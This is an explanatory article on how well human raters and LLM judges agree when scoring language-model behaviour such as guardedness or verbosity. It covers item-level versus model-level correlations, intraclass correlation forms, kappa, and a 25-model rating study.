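# Agreement between human raters and LLM judges on model behaviour, for single responses and for model averages

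## Behavioural ratings and the two levels of agreement

A behavioural rating is a number that describes how a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT or Claude) answers a user. A rater reads the user's message and the model's response, then scores a statement such as "this response is cautious" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Developers want these scores because two models can have the same factual knowledge and still respond to users quite differently. For example, one may refuse a borderline question that the other answers at length.

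Paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so researchers now often have another language model, called an LLM judge, do the rating. Human raters and LLM judges often agree weakly on single responses and much better on each model's average, so whether the judge's scores can replace people's depends a good deal on which of the two is compared. For example, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports that people's and judges' ratings of guardedness correlated at .60 for single responses and .78 for model averages.

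### Rating the manner of an answer

Suppose a user asks when the Roman Empire fell. An examiner can mark the reply against a reference date, and two competent examiners with the same key should hardly ever differ. A behavioural rater instead judges the reply against a statement such as "The AI provided more information than what was asked for", which Contreras applied to this same question. A model that writes "476, in the West" and a model that adds four paragraphs on the Goths and Byzantium may both be right, yet they belong at opposite ends of that scale. The LLM judges in that study were told to "Focus on HOW the AI communicates, not whether its answer is correct."

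Such a statement has no answer key. One reader takes the paragraph on Byzantium as padding, while another thinks an honest answer needs it. A high score is also not good in itself. Among the prompts in the same study, caution probably suits a question about magic mushrooms and depression better than one about how many litter boxes two cats need.

Researchers use human ratings in place of an answer key. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the field treats human scores as the gold standard and grades an automatic evaluator by its correlation with them. This standard is imperfect because people disagree with one another, and researchers usually report how closely they agree as an intraclass correlation.

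### How people and LLM judges produce a rating

A human rater typically works through a web page that shows the conversation and then the statements, each with a labelled five-point scale. An LLM judge gets the same material as text, in a prompt that often includes a few scored examples and asks for only numbers in return. It helps if people and the judge respond to the same statements, because otherwise a low correlation could come from differences in wording alone.

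An LLM judge can score one response at a time, pick the better of two, or rank a whole set. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), calls these pointwise, pairwise and listwise evaluation. The methods can give inconsistent results. A judge can give response A a 5 and response B a 4, yet fail to prefer A consistently when it compares the two side by side. Li, Dong and colleagues also warn that a judge's scores can change with the prompt template. An LLM judge is therefore a model together with its instructions, and a result for one set of instructions may not hold for another.

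Older automatic measures avoid these problems, but they measure how much of a response's wording overlaps with a reference text, which captures very little of the quality of open-ended writing. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), where models filled gaps in stories, the strongest correlation between any overlap measure and any quality rating was .141. For deference or caution, there is usually no reference text to compare against, so the practical choice is between human raters and LLM judges.

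### Models, prompts, samples and raters

The data behind a comparison of human and judge ratings have a nested structure:

- Several models each answer the same set of prompts.
- Each model answers each prompt once or more. Models generate text with an element of chance, so the same prompt can produce a terse answer on one run and a rambling one on the next. Each run is a sample.
- One or more people, and one or more LLM judges, rate each response.

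A response, or item, is one answer by one model to one prompt. Contreras's collection has 2,500 responses, from 25 models answering 20 prompts five times each. An LLM judge can rate all of them, but people usually rate only some, and different people rate different responses. The human score for a response is therefore often the average of ratings from two or three people who may have seen no other response in common. Some researchers use several LLM judges, called a judge ensemble, and combine their scores for each response by mean, median or vote.

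Evaluation datasets nearly always have fewer models than inputs. Gao and colleagues put the usual range at a few to dozens of models and tens to thousands of inputs. SummEval, a widely used collection of rated news summaries, covers 16 models and 100 articles, which gives 1,600 summaries to compare individually but only 16 model averages.

### Item-level and model-level correlation

A correlation coefficient summarises the relation between two columns of scores as a number from −1 to 1. Three versions are common in this literature.

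Pearson's *r* measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line. It is 1 when every pair lies exactly on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Spearman's *ρ* is Pearson's *r* computed on ranks, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Kendall's *τ* is the share of all pairs of responses (or models) that both raters put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Ratings from 1 to 5 produce many ties, and a variant, *τ*-b, adjusts for them.

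The choice of coefficient tends to matter less than the choice of what goes into the columns. Write $x_{ij}$ for the human score of model $i$'s response to prompt $j$, and $y_{ij}$ for the judge's score of the same response, with $N$ models and $M$ prompts. The item-level correlation pools every response, whichever model wrote it:

$$r_{\text{item}} = \mathrm{corr}(x_{ij},\, y_{ij}) \quad \text{over all } N \times M \text{ responses.}$$

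The model-level correlation first averages each model's scores over the prompts and then compares the averages:

$$r_{\text{model}} = \mathrm{corr}(\bar{x}_i,\, \bar{y}_i) \quad \text{over the } N \text{ models, where } \bar{x}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} x_{ij} \text{ and likewise for } \bar{y}_i.$$

If each model answers each prompt several times, each answer counts as a separate response in the item-level correlation, and each model's average covers all its answers to all prompts.

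An invented example shows how much the two levels of agreement can differ. Three models each answer four prompts once. Each cell lists the human score for caution first and the judge's score second.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 1 | 4 / 3 | 2 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 2.50 / 2.50 |
| B | 4 / 2 | 2 / 4 | 5 / 3 | 1 / 2 | 3.00 / 2.75 |
| C | 3 / 2 | 5 / 4 | 2 / 5 | 4 / 3 | 3.50 / 3.50 |

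For the item-level correlation, take the twelve pairs and subtract from each score the overall average of its column, 3.00 for the people and 2.92 for the judge. Multiply the two differences in each pair and add up the products, which gives 3.0. The squared differences add up to 22.0 for the people and 14.9 for the judge. Pearson's *r* is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares:

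$$r_{\text{item}} = \frac{3.0}{\sqrt{22.0 \times 14.9}} \approx .17$$

Human and judge scores coincide on just one response of the twelve.

Now do the same with the three pairs of averages. The products add up to 0.50, and the squares to 0.50 and 0.54, so

$$r_{\text{model}} = \frac{0.50}{\sqrt{0.50 \times 0.54}} \approx .96$$

Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients for the averages are both 1, because the human raters and the judge both rank the models A, B, C from least to most cautious. The calculations for single responses and for averages use the same ratings.

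Three models are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but too few to test a judge, because a judge that produced its averages at random would match the human order one time in six. Five models are not much better. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports a model-level Spearman correlation of .60 over five models, with a *p*-value of .28. If there were no relation, a correlation at least that far from zero would still occur by chance in more than a quarter of such studies.

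Papers use different names for these quantities, so readers need to check the definitions in each one. Gao and colleagues call the item-level correlation defined above "global level" and the model-level correlation "system level". Their "item level" is a correlation computed inside each model across prompts and then averaged over models. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) uses "summary-level" for the pooled correlation and "sample-level" for a correlation across models within each prompt, averaged over prompts. Other papers use "instance-level" or "segment-level" for correlations on single responses. In the toy table, the within-prompt correlation is .16, close to the pooled .17, but it is the average of four very unstable values, ranging from −.87 on prompt 3 to .94 on prompt 1.

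Such differences in definition change conclusions. Gao and colleagues combined four ways of grouping the scores with the three coefficients and ranked 32 automatic evaluators by each of the twelve resulting measures. On SummEval, no two measures produced the same ranking, and changing the grouping altered the rankings more than changing only the coefficient did. Across their six datasets, Pearson's *r* on pooled responses was best at distinguishing between evaluators, and model-level grouping was worst, which is unsurprising given how few models each dataset contains. However, a measure that distinguishes well between evaluators on single responses does not show how well they agree with human raters about models.

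### Perfect correlation, different scores

Even a correlation of 1 does not mean that two raters gave the same scores. Take four responses:

| Response | Human | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |

All three coefficients equal 1, even though the judge scores every response one point higher than people do. If a company reviewed every response with a caution score of 4 or more, the human scores would send one response to review and the judge's scores would send two. A judge that uses a narrower range of scores than people do causes the same kind of problem. If people give 1, 3 and 5 and the judge gives 2, 2.5 and 3, the correlation is again perfect, although the judge gives only a 3 to the response that people scored 5.

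The same thing happens in real data, at both levels. In *FindLink* (2026), a paper on assessing proposed connections between scientific findings, the average human and judge scores for 12 systems correlate at .958. Yet people gave one of those systems, Hunyuan-7B, an average of 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 5, while the judge gave it 2.25.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares single ratings from two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with human ratings. The models' scores had correlations of only .275 and .340 with human scores, and were about 23 and 10 points higher on average. These are separate problems, because subtracting a constant from a model's scores would remove the leniency but would not change the correlation.

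For this reason *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, advises interpreting correlation and agreement separately, since correlation measures whether the judge ranks items in the same order as the experts and agreement measures whether it assigns the same labels. In the 13 reviewed studies that report a correlation, it ranges from .40 to .94, with a median of .69, but a correlation alone does not show how often the judge's label would match the expert's. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) applies both tests in turn. Of 54 LLM judges, 36 reached a correlation of at least .80 with people, and only 27 of those also passed a test using Cohen's kappa, which measures how often labels are identical, corrected for matches expected by chance.

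Different uses of ratings require different levels of agreement. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is more guarded than its predecessors needs the averages in the right order, and in the toy table of three models the judge's averages are. A company that wants to catch each over-cautious answer before a customer sees it needs the single scores to be right, but the same judge's scores differ from the human ratings by two points or more on five of the twelve responses. For example, people gave model C's answer to prompt 3 a 2, and the judge gave it a 5. A judge may therefore be useful for ranking models but unreliable on single responses, so users need to know how well agreement at one level predicts agreement at the other.

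## Intraclass correlations as a measure of rater agreement

Unlike Pearson's *r*, an intraclass correlation (ICC) can compare any number of raters at once, and some versions count a constant gap between raters as disagreement. Studies of LLM judges use ICCs to report how closely raters agree with one another and to compare the human raters' average score with the judge's score.

Every ICC has the same basic shape, which Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write as

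$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance of interest}}{\text{variance of interest} + \text{unwanted variance}}$$

An ICC for ratings estimates reliability, because the variance of interest comes from real differences between the things people rate. It equals .5 when the unwanted variance is as large as the variance of interest. Versions of the ICC differ in which variance counts as unwanted. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, set out six versions and complained that researchers often failed to report which one they had used. In their example, the ICC ranges from .17 to .91 depending on the version.

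### Six targets and four raters

In that example four raters score six targets, "target" being the general word for whatever the raters score. For model behaviour it is usually a response. Shrout and Fleiss call the raters "judges", but they are best thought of here as four people. The textbook chapter *Intraclass Correlation* reprints the ratings with their averages:

| Target | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Average |
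|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7.50 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4.75 |
| Average | 7.67 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 6.67 | 5.29 |

The raters differ in strictness. Rater 1's lowest score is 6, and rater 2's highest is 5. But they order the targets in much the same way, and all four gave target 5 their top score, though rater 3 scored target 3 equally high.

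The analysis of variance separates these two facts. Write $z_{ij}$ for the rating of target $i$ by rater $j$, with $n$ targets and $k$ raters, and suppose that

$$z_{ij} = \mu + t_i + c_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $t_i$ is target $i$'s deviation from it, $c_j$ is rater $j$'s general leniency or strictness, and $e_{ij}$ is the remainder. The remainder includes both random error and rater $j$'s particular reaction to target $i$. The two can't be separated when each rater rates each target only once.

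Three mean squares measure the spread from each source:

$$MS_T = \frac{k}{n-1}\sum_i(\bar z_{i\cdot}-\bar z)^2, \qquad MS_R = \frac{n}{k-1}\sum_j(\bar z_{\cdot j}-\bar z)^2,$$

$$MS_E = \frac{1}{(n-1)(k-1)}\sum_{i,j}(z_{ij}-\bar z_{i\cdot}-\bar z_{\cdot j}+\bar z)^2$$

The between-target mean square $MS_T$ uses the row averages, the between-rater mean square $MS_R$ uses the column averages, and the residual mean square $MS_E$ uses the variation that neither set of averages explains. The squared distances of the six row averages from 5.29 add up to 14.05, so $MS_T = 4 \times 14.05 / 5 = 11.24$. Similar arithmetic gives $MS_R = 32.49$ and $MS_E = 1.02$.

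$MS_T$ is still not a clean measure of how much the targets differ. Six identical targets would get slightly different averages, because some error survives in each average. If the raters are a random sample from a larger pool, the expected values are

$$E(MS_T) = k\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2, \qquad E(MS_R) = n\sigma_R^2+\sigma_E^2, \qquad E(MS_E)=\sigma_E^2$$

Solving for the variances gives $\sigma_T^2 = (11.24-1.02)/4 = 2.56$ for targets and $\sigma_R^2 = (32.49-1.02)/6 = 5.24$ for raters, with a residual variance of $\sigma_E^2 = 1.02$. About 59% of the variance in a single rating comes from differences between raters and 29% from differences between targets. The same method extends to other sources of variance, such as models and prompts.

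### The formulas and the designs they fit

If differences in strictness count as error, the ICC for one rating is the target variance over the total of all three:

$$\text{ICC(2,1)} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_R^2+\sigma_E^2} = \frac{2.56}{2.56+5.24+1.02} = .29$$

This is the absolute-agreement form. Dropping $\sigma_R^2$ from the denominator gives the consistency form, ICC(3,1), which is $2.56/3.58 = .71$.

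Neither formula works when different people rate each target, because nobody can then tell a strict rater from a poor response. All the scatter around a target's own average goes into one within-target mean square:

$$MS_W = \frac{1}{n(k-1)}\sum_{i,j}(z_{ij}-\bar z_{i\cdot})^2$$

It is 6.26 in the example, and leads to the one-way form, ICC(1,1). Substituting mean squares for variances gives all six formulas:

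| Form | One rating | Average of $k$ ratings | Rating design |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way: ICC(1,1) and ICC(1,*k*) | $\dfrac{MS_T-MS_W}{MS_T+(k-1)MS_W}$ | $\dfrac{MS_T-MS_W}{MS_T}$ | Different raters score each target |
| Agreement: ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,*k*) | $\dfrac{MS_T-MS_E}{MS_T+(k-1)MS_E+\frac{k}{n}(MS_R-MS_E)}$ | $\dfrac{MS_T-MS_E}{MS_T+\frac{1}{n}(MS_R-MS_E)}$ | The same raters score every target and stand for a larger pool |
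| Consistency: ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,*k*) | $\dfrac{MS_T-MS_E}{MS_T+(k-1)MS_E}$ | $\dfrac{MS_T-MS_E}{MS_T}$ | The same raters score every target and are the only ones of interest |

ICC(3,*k*) is the same quantity as Cronbach's alpha, familiar from questionnaire research. It needs one extra assumption, that raters have no particular reactions to particular targets.

Many recent papers instead use the labels from McGraw and Wong (1996), *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*. ICC(A,1) is the same as ICC(2,1), and ICC(C,1) is the same as ICC(3,1), where A stands for agreement and C for consistency. ICC(A,*k*) and ICC(C,*k*) are the versions for the mean of *k* ratings. Liljequist and colleagues prefer these labels because the letter shows whether a coefficient measures agreement or consistency.

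The one-way form fits human ratings of model behaviour if the raters change from response to response. LLM judges usually rate every response, so either of the other two forms can be used for them.

### Why one table gives six values

| Form | One rating | Average of four |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | .17 | .44 |
| Agreement | .29 | .62 |
| Consistency | .71 | .91 |

The gap between .29 and .71 comes entirely from differences in the raters' strictness. If a company sends each response to whichever of the four raters is free, the scores depend more on the rater than on the response, and .29 is the relevant figure. If rater 1 scores every response, that rater's leniency raises all the scores equally and doesn't change their order, so .71 is the better guide.

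The one-way value of .17 is too low for these data. The one-way formula assumes that each target has different raters, so it subtracts an allowance for differences in their strictness from the variance of the targets' averages. But the same four raters scored all six targets, so this allowance wrongly cuts the estimated target variance from 2.56 to 1.24. Shrout and Fleiss warn that ICC(1,1) underestimates reliability in such a design. If different raters with the same range of strictness had scored each target, the one-way value would have averaged about .29, the same as the agreement form.

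Statisticians have disagreed about whether consistency counts as reliability. John Bartko argued in 1976 that only agreement does. Shrout and Fleiss thought his rule could mislead. If the same raters score everything and a researcher correlates their average score with another variable, differences in the raters' strictness do not affect the correlation. The same argument applies when one LLM judge ranks all the models, but not when its scores are compared with a fixed threshold or when someone replaces the judge with another.

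Liljequist and colleagues suggest computing all three single-rating values and comparing them, which is simpler than choosing a form in advance. If the values are nearly equal, the raters do not differ systematically in strictness, and the one-way value is sufficient. If consistency is higher than agreement, the raters do differ, and a paper should report both values. An *F*-test can confirm the difference. In the example, $MS_R/MS_E$ is about 32, far larger than chance would produce with equally strict raters.

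### One rater and the average of several

The averaged forms need no separate derivation. Averaging over $k$ raters leaves the target variance as it was and divides the unwanted variance by $k$, provided that the raters' errors are independent. Putting this into the basic ratio gives the Spearman–Brown formula, with $\rho_1$ for the reliability of one rating and $\rho_k$ for that of the average:

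$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

With $\rho_1 = .29$ and $k = 4$, the formula gives $1.16/1.87 = .62$, as in the table. It also links the other two pairs.

Papers often report only the value for the average, which is always the more flattering one if the raters agree at all. Solving for $\rho_1$ recovers the other:

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\rho_k}{k-(k-1)\,\rho_k}$$

Shrout and Fleiss describe a 1972 study in which 30 observers rated the interpersonal warmth of 15 people. The researcher correctly reported a reliability of .90 for the average of all 30 observers, but then drew conclusions about single observers. The reliability of a single observer was $.90/(30-29\times.90) = .23$. Shrout and Fleiss advise reporting both values in such cases. The same advice applies to anyone who validates an ensemble of six LLM judges and then runs only one of them to save money.

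### Comparing people with a judge

To compare people with an LLM judge, researchers usually build a table with one row per response and two columns, one for the average human score and one for the judge's score or the average score from several judges. They then compute ICC(A,1) with $k = 2$.

With two columns the formula simplifies. Let $s_h$ and $s_y$ be the standard deviations of the human and judge columns, $\bar h$ and $\bar y$ their means, and $r$ the Pearson correlation between them. Apart from a small correction that vanishes as the number of responses grows,

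$$\text{ICC(A,1)} \approx r \times \frac{2\,s_h s_y}{s_h^2+s_y^2+(\bar h-\bar y)^2}$$

The fraction is 1 when the columns have the same mean and spread, and smaller otherwise. So the agreement ICC is Pearson's *r*, reduced if the judge is too strict or lenient, or if it uses a wider or narrower range of scores than people do.

The two invented judges described earlier had perfect correlations with people. The one that scored all four responses a point higher has an ICC(A,1) of .77. The one that gave 2, 2.5 and 3 where people gave 1, 3 and 5 has an ICC of only .47 even in the consistency form, because that form is unaffected by a constant shift but is lowered by a difference in spread.

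A high two-column ICC means the judge's ratings are close to the human panel's average. The judge may agree less well with individual panel members, because averaging removes much of the disagreement between them.

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, asked 16 managers and an LLM judge to rate ten business recommendations written by an AI model. They used correlations instead of the ICC because reliability coefficients assume that raters are interchangeable and calibrated alike, which a machine and a panel of managers are not. That is a good reason if the judge only has to rank responses. Anyone who wants to replace the managers' scores with the judge's needs to test whether the two are interchangeable, and here they were not. Pearson's *r* was .729, but on a scale from 1 to 5 the judge's scores averaged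 3.53 and the managers' 4.58. The judge came within one point of the managers' average in only 57.5% of cases.

### The grading-scale study

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, used two-column ICCs to test whether the range of the grading scale affects agreement between humans and LLM judges. Twelve graduate students and six LLM judges each scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. If the scale changed only the units, the LLM judges' scores would agree with the human scores equally well on all three.

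Over all 150 items, the ICC between the students' average and the six judges' average was .853 on the 0–5 scale, .840 on 0–100 and .805 on 0–10. The paper recommends 0–5 on this basis, but the lead over 0–100 is only .013. Among the individual judges, Gemini and Mistral agreed with people slightly better on 0–100 than on 0–5, and Llama did equally well on both. Agreement was more consistently weak on 0–10, though that scale had the highest agreement of the three on MT-Bench.

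The choice of benchmark made far more difference than the choice of scale:

| Benchmark | What raters score | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | .905 | .878 | .928 |
| MoralChoice | Moral judgments | .891 | .843 | .857 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity of statements | .862 | .832 | .834 |
| SummEval | Quality of summaries | .582 | .463 | .567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of answers | .565 | .404 | .476 |
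| MT-Bench | Quality of open-ended answers | .517 | .570 | .470 |
| All 150 items | | .853 | .805 | .840 |

The 0–5 value is below .60 on three of the six benchmarks, although the pooled value in the bottom row suggests good agreement. The pooled value is also well above the average of the six separate values, which is .72. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute such inflated pooled figures mainly to benchmarks with a clear signal, which supply much of the variance. Differences in average score between benchmarks probably also raise the pooled value. If people and judges both give sentence pairs lower scores on average than chat answers, that difference counts as target variance and raises the ICC, although it doesn't help distinguish one chat answer from another. Behavioural ratings such as caution or deference are more like the three benchmarks with the lowest values than like sentence similarity.

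The judges' agreement with one another followed the same pattern. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC for the panel of six LLM judges was .944 over all items, but .632 on MT-Bench and .573 on SummEval, where the students' panel had ICCs of .899 and .930. The results tables do not label these panel values as single or averaged. If they are averaged, as the high values suggest, the inverse Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of $.573/(6-5\times.573) = .18$ for a single LLM judge on SummEval.

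Single judges also differed in how closely they agreed with people. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o had an ICC of .816 with the students' average and Mistral-7B had .596, so the ensemble's ICC of .853 does not describe any single judge. Some judges scored inconsistently from one scale to another. After Li, Zhao and colleagues converted the three scales to a common range, Mistral's three sets of scores for MT-Bench had an ICC of .479 with one another.

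### When the responses barely differ

An ICC depends on how much the responses differ as well as on the raters. If the six targets in the worked example were half as far from their common mean, and the four raters were as strict and as error-prone as before, the target variance would fall from 2.56 to 0.64. The consistency form would drop from .71 to .39 and the agreement form from .29 to .09. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range.

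In the grading-scale study, the judges' average on the 0–5 scale was closer to the students' average on MT-Bench than on any other benchmark, with a typical gap of 0.43 points (8.5% of the scale). Yet MT-Bench had the lowest ICC on that scale. On ToxiGen, the typical gap was 0.65 points and the ICC was .862. The likely explanation is that most MT-Bench answers got similar scores, so even small errors were large compared with the differences between answers, while the toxicity scores spread across the scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues advise reporting the average gap alongside the ICC for this reason.

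The managers' ratings were close to the ceiling, with averages between 4.45 and 4.66 out of 5 for the four qualities they rated. Ozturk Birim and colleagues report no ICC between the managers and the judge, but the two-column formula shows how scores bunched this closely would lower it. If the correlation stays at .729, the gap between the means stays at 1.05, and the human and judge columns have the same standard deviation, the agreement ICC would be about .47 for a standard deviation of 1 point, .23 for half a point, and .07 for a quarter of a point. It falls because the same one-point difference in strictness becomes larger relative to the differences between responses.

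Restricted range can also be blamed too readily for a poor result. For actionability, meaning how readily a manager could carry out the advice, the rank correlation between judge and managers was only .530 and not statistically significant. Ozturk Birim and colleagues attribute this to near-ceiling scores. But the managers' average was slightly higher for adherence to constraints (4.66, against 4.61 for actionability), and the correlation there was .898. Actionability differed from the other qualities in the judge's average, which was 4.10 for actionability and 3.50 or less for the others. With only ten responses, chance could also explain much of the difference between the two correlations.

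Near-ceiling scores may partly explain why the managers agreed so little with each other. The average rank correlation between two managers was .158, which Ozturk Birim and colleagues compare with the judge's correlation of .715 with the managers' average. This comparison favours the judge, because an average of 16 people has much less random error than one person's scores. If every pair of managers correlated at .158, we would expect a single manager to correlate at about .34 with the average of the other fifteen. The judge's correlation is still higher than that, but by a smaller margin.

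### Cut-offs, and when to use kappa or alpha

Papers often describe an ICC with a label such as "good" or "excellent", and two sets of cut-offs for these labels are in common use. Under Cicchetti's 1994 cut-offs, values below .40 are poor, .40 to .59 fair, .60 to .74 good, and anything higher excellent. Under Koo and Li's 2016 cut-offs, as *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* summarises them, values below .50 are poor, .50 to .75 moderate, .75 to .90 good, and anything higher excellent. The grading-scale study's pooled ICC of .853 is therefore excellent by Cicchetti's cut-offs and good by Koo and Li's.

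These are only conventions. The worked example can rate anywhere from poor to excellent on either scale, depending only on which of the six formulas one uses. Sampling error can be just as large. With six targets, the 95% confidence interval around the consistency value of .71 runs from about .34 to .95, which covers all four of Koo and Li's categories. Their reporting advice is more useful than their labels. They ask authors to state the statistical model, whether the value is for one rating or an average, whether it measures agreement or consistency, and the confidence interval.

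An ICC also assumes that the distances between scores are meaningful. If two raters only sort responses into categories, such as "refuses" and "answers", Cohen's kappa is a better choice. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, show that with two categories Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are equal, so a paper that lists all three gives no more evidence than a paper that lists one. Kappa adds information because it also falls when the judge uses a label more or less often than people do.

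If people label ten of 100 responses over-cautious and a judge flags five of those and no others, the two sets of labels match in 95% of cases, Pearson's *r* is .69 and kappa is .64. A judge that never flagged anything would still match people 90% of the time, but its kappa would be zero. Kappa has a problem similar to restricted range, because a few mismatches can bring it close to zero when nearly every response has the same label.

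For ordered ratings such as 1 to 5, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5, or another coefficient that takes the order into account. Krippendorff's alpha also does this, and it can be calculated with more than two raters and with missing scores, so it suits a study in which each person rates only some of the responses. With two categories and complete data, it is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa, the usual extension of kappa to several raters. The difference is about .001 for three judges and 100 responses, so there is no point in reporting both.

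## A study of 25 models rated by people and LLM judges

The guardedness correlations of .60 and .78 come from *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* (Contreras, 2026). Contreras wrote a personality questionnaire for language models, and the study mainly tested whether a model's answers about itself match how it behaves. For this test, both people and LLM judges rated real responses. The study has circulated under more than one title, and its later version corrects an error in the scoring of the questionnaire. The human–judge figures are the same in both versions.

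### Prompts and rating statements

The 25 models come from 17 developers and include different sizes from the same family, such as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. Contreras wrote 20 prompts, four for each of five traits, in the lowercase, barely punctuated style of real chat messages. Each model answered each prompt five times. Raters scored a response on all five traits, whichever trait the prompt was written to test.

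| Trait | What the statement claims about the response | One of the four prompts for the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | It addresses the user's own situation and is not generic | How to identify pills found in a teenager's backpack |
| Deference | It defers to the user and does not offer a judgment of its own | A plan to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes |
| Boldness | It takes an original approach, not a conventional one | A team name for accountants who play kickball |
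| Guardedness | It holds back from fully engaging with the request | A thriller scene about getting a fake driver's licence |
| Verbosity | It gives more information than the user asked for | The difference between a crocodile and an alligator |

Each statement also had a reversed wording, for example that the AI fully engaged with the request. The software chose one wording at random for each rating, and Contreras flipped the reversed scores afterwards. This stops people who tend to agree with any statement from pushing up the scores for a whole trait. It probably also lowers agreement on single responses, because two such people who see opposite wordings will give the same response different scores even if they read it the same way.

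### The people and the judges

The human raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants, and all lived in English-speaking countries. Each participant practised on two responses with feedback, then rated six responses and a check response that had reference scores. Contreras kept 151 of the 159 participants, which gives 906 ratings. These cover 300 of the 2,500 responses, with about three ratings per response and at least two for all but five.

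Contreras chose the check responses from ones on which the judges had agreed, and did not automatically exclude people who missed the reference scores. This was sensible, because excluding them would probably have left the people who rate most like LLM judges, and the study would then have overstated how well people and judges agree.

The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the same statements as the people, with four scored examples in the prompt, and together rated all 2,500 responses. No judge rated models from its own provider, since LLM judges may favour their own outputs. The 15 models from other developers therefore had three judges, and their ensemble score is the median. The ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had two judges, and their ensemble score is the mean.

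Under this rule, different ensembles rated the Claude and Gemini models. If GPT-5.4 were a harsher judge than the other two, OpenAI's models would benefit because it didn't rate them. The judges differed little in strictness, so the distortion is probably small.

The same ten models also have fewer human ratings. The study sampled by developer family, so models from a family of three or four probably shared its quota. People rated an average of 8.7 responses per model for these ten and 14.2 for the other 15. GPT-5.4's human score comes from 17 ratings of seven responses, which cover at most seven of the 20 prompts. Amazon's Nova 2 Pro, by contrast, has 57 ratings of 19 responses.

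### Agreement within each group

Contreras reports one intraclass correlation for the people and another for the judges, but they take different forms. The human values are ICC(2,*k*), for an average of several people, and the judges' values are ICC(2,1), for a single judge. Li and colleagues, in the grading-scale study, computed both forms for both groups. For Contreras's data, the Spearman–Brown formula fills in the missing forms if we take three ratings per response:

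| Trait | Average of the people, ICC(2,*k*) | One person (implied) | One judge, ICC(2,1) | Average of three judges (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .07 | .488 | .74 |
| Deference | .20 | .08 | .308 | .57 |
| Boldness | .25 | .10 | .425 | .69 |
| Guardedness | .43 | .20 | .819 | .93 |
| Verbosity | .42 | .19 | .612 | .83 |

The two reported columns understate the difference between the groups. For responsiveness, a single person's rating has a reliability of about .07, and .488 is about seven times that, whereas it is less than three times the reported .18. Even for guardedness, about 80% of the variance in one person's ratings comes from something other than differences between the responses.

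The judges' higher ICCs do not show that they rate behaviour better than people do. Three language models may agree because they read a response correctly or because they share habits, and an ICC cannot distinguish the two. The judges' ICCs also come from a different set of responses, the 1,499 that all three judges rated, while the human ICCs come from the 300.

Before collecting the data, Contreras decided that the judges' ratings of a trait would need support from human ratings if the average correlation between pairs of judges was below .65. Guardedness (.833) was well above this threshold and verbosity (.659) just above it, while responsiveness (.527), boldness (.481) and deference (.324) were below it. These correlations are only slightly higher than the ICCs in the table, so the judges must have been about equally strict. The largest difference is for boldness, which has a correlation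 of .481 and an ICC of .425.

The judges' average Pearson correlation for guardedness is high, at .833, but it may depend on a minority of responses. Their average Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, is .670. Such a gap tends to appear when most scores are close together and a few are far away. That would fit the prompts, since topics such as crocodiles and litter boxes give a model little reason to be guarded. The judges may have agreed very well on which responses were clearly guarded, but less well on how to order the rest.

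### Whether a two-way ICC suits these ratings

The formula for ICC(2,*k*) assumes that every rater scores every response. With 151 people and 300 responses, that would require 45,300 ratings. The study has 906, or 2% of that number, so its design is much closer to the one-way case.

The choice of label may have made little difference to the numbers. If the calculation puts the first rating of each response in one column, the second in another and the third in another, regardless of who gave them, each column mixes strict and lenient people, and the column averages differ only by chance. $MS_R$ is then about as large as $MS_E$, and the two-way formula gives nearly the same result as the one-way ICC(1,*k*). A statistical model could instead estimate each person's strictness, but with only six ratings per person, the estimates would be imprecise.

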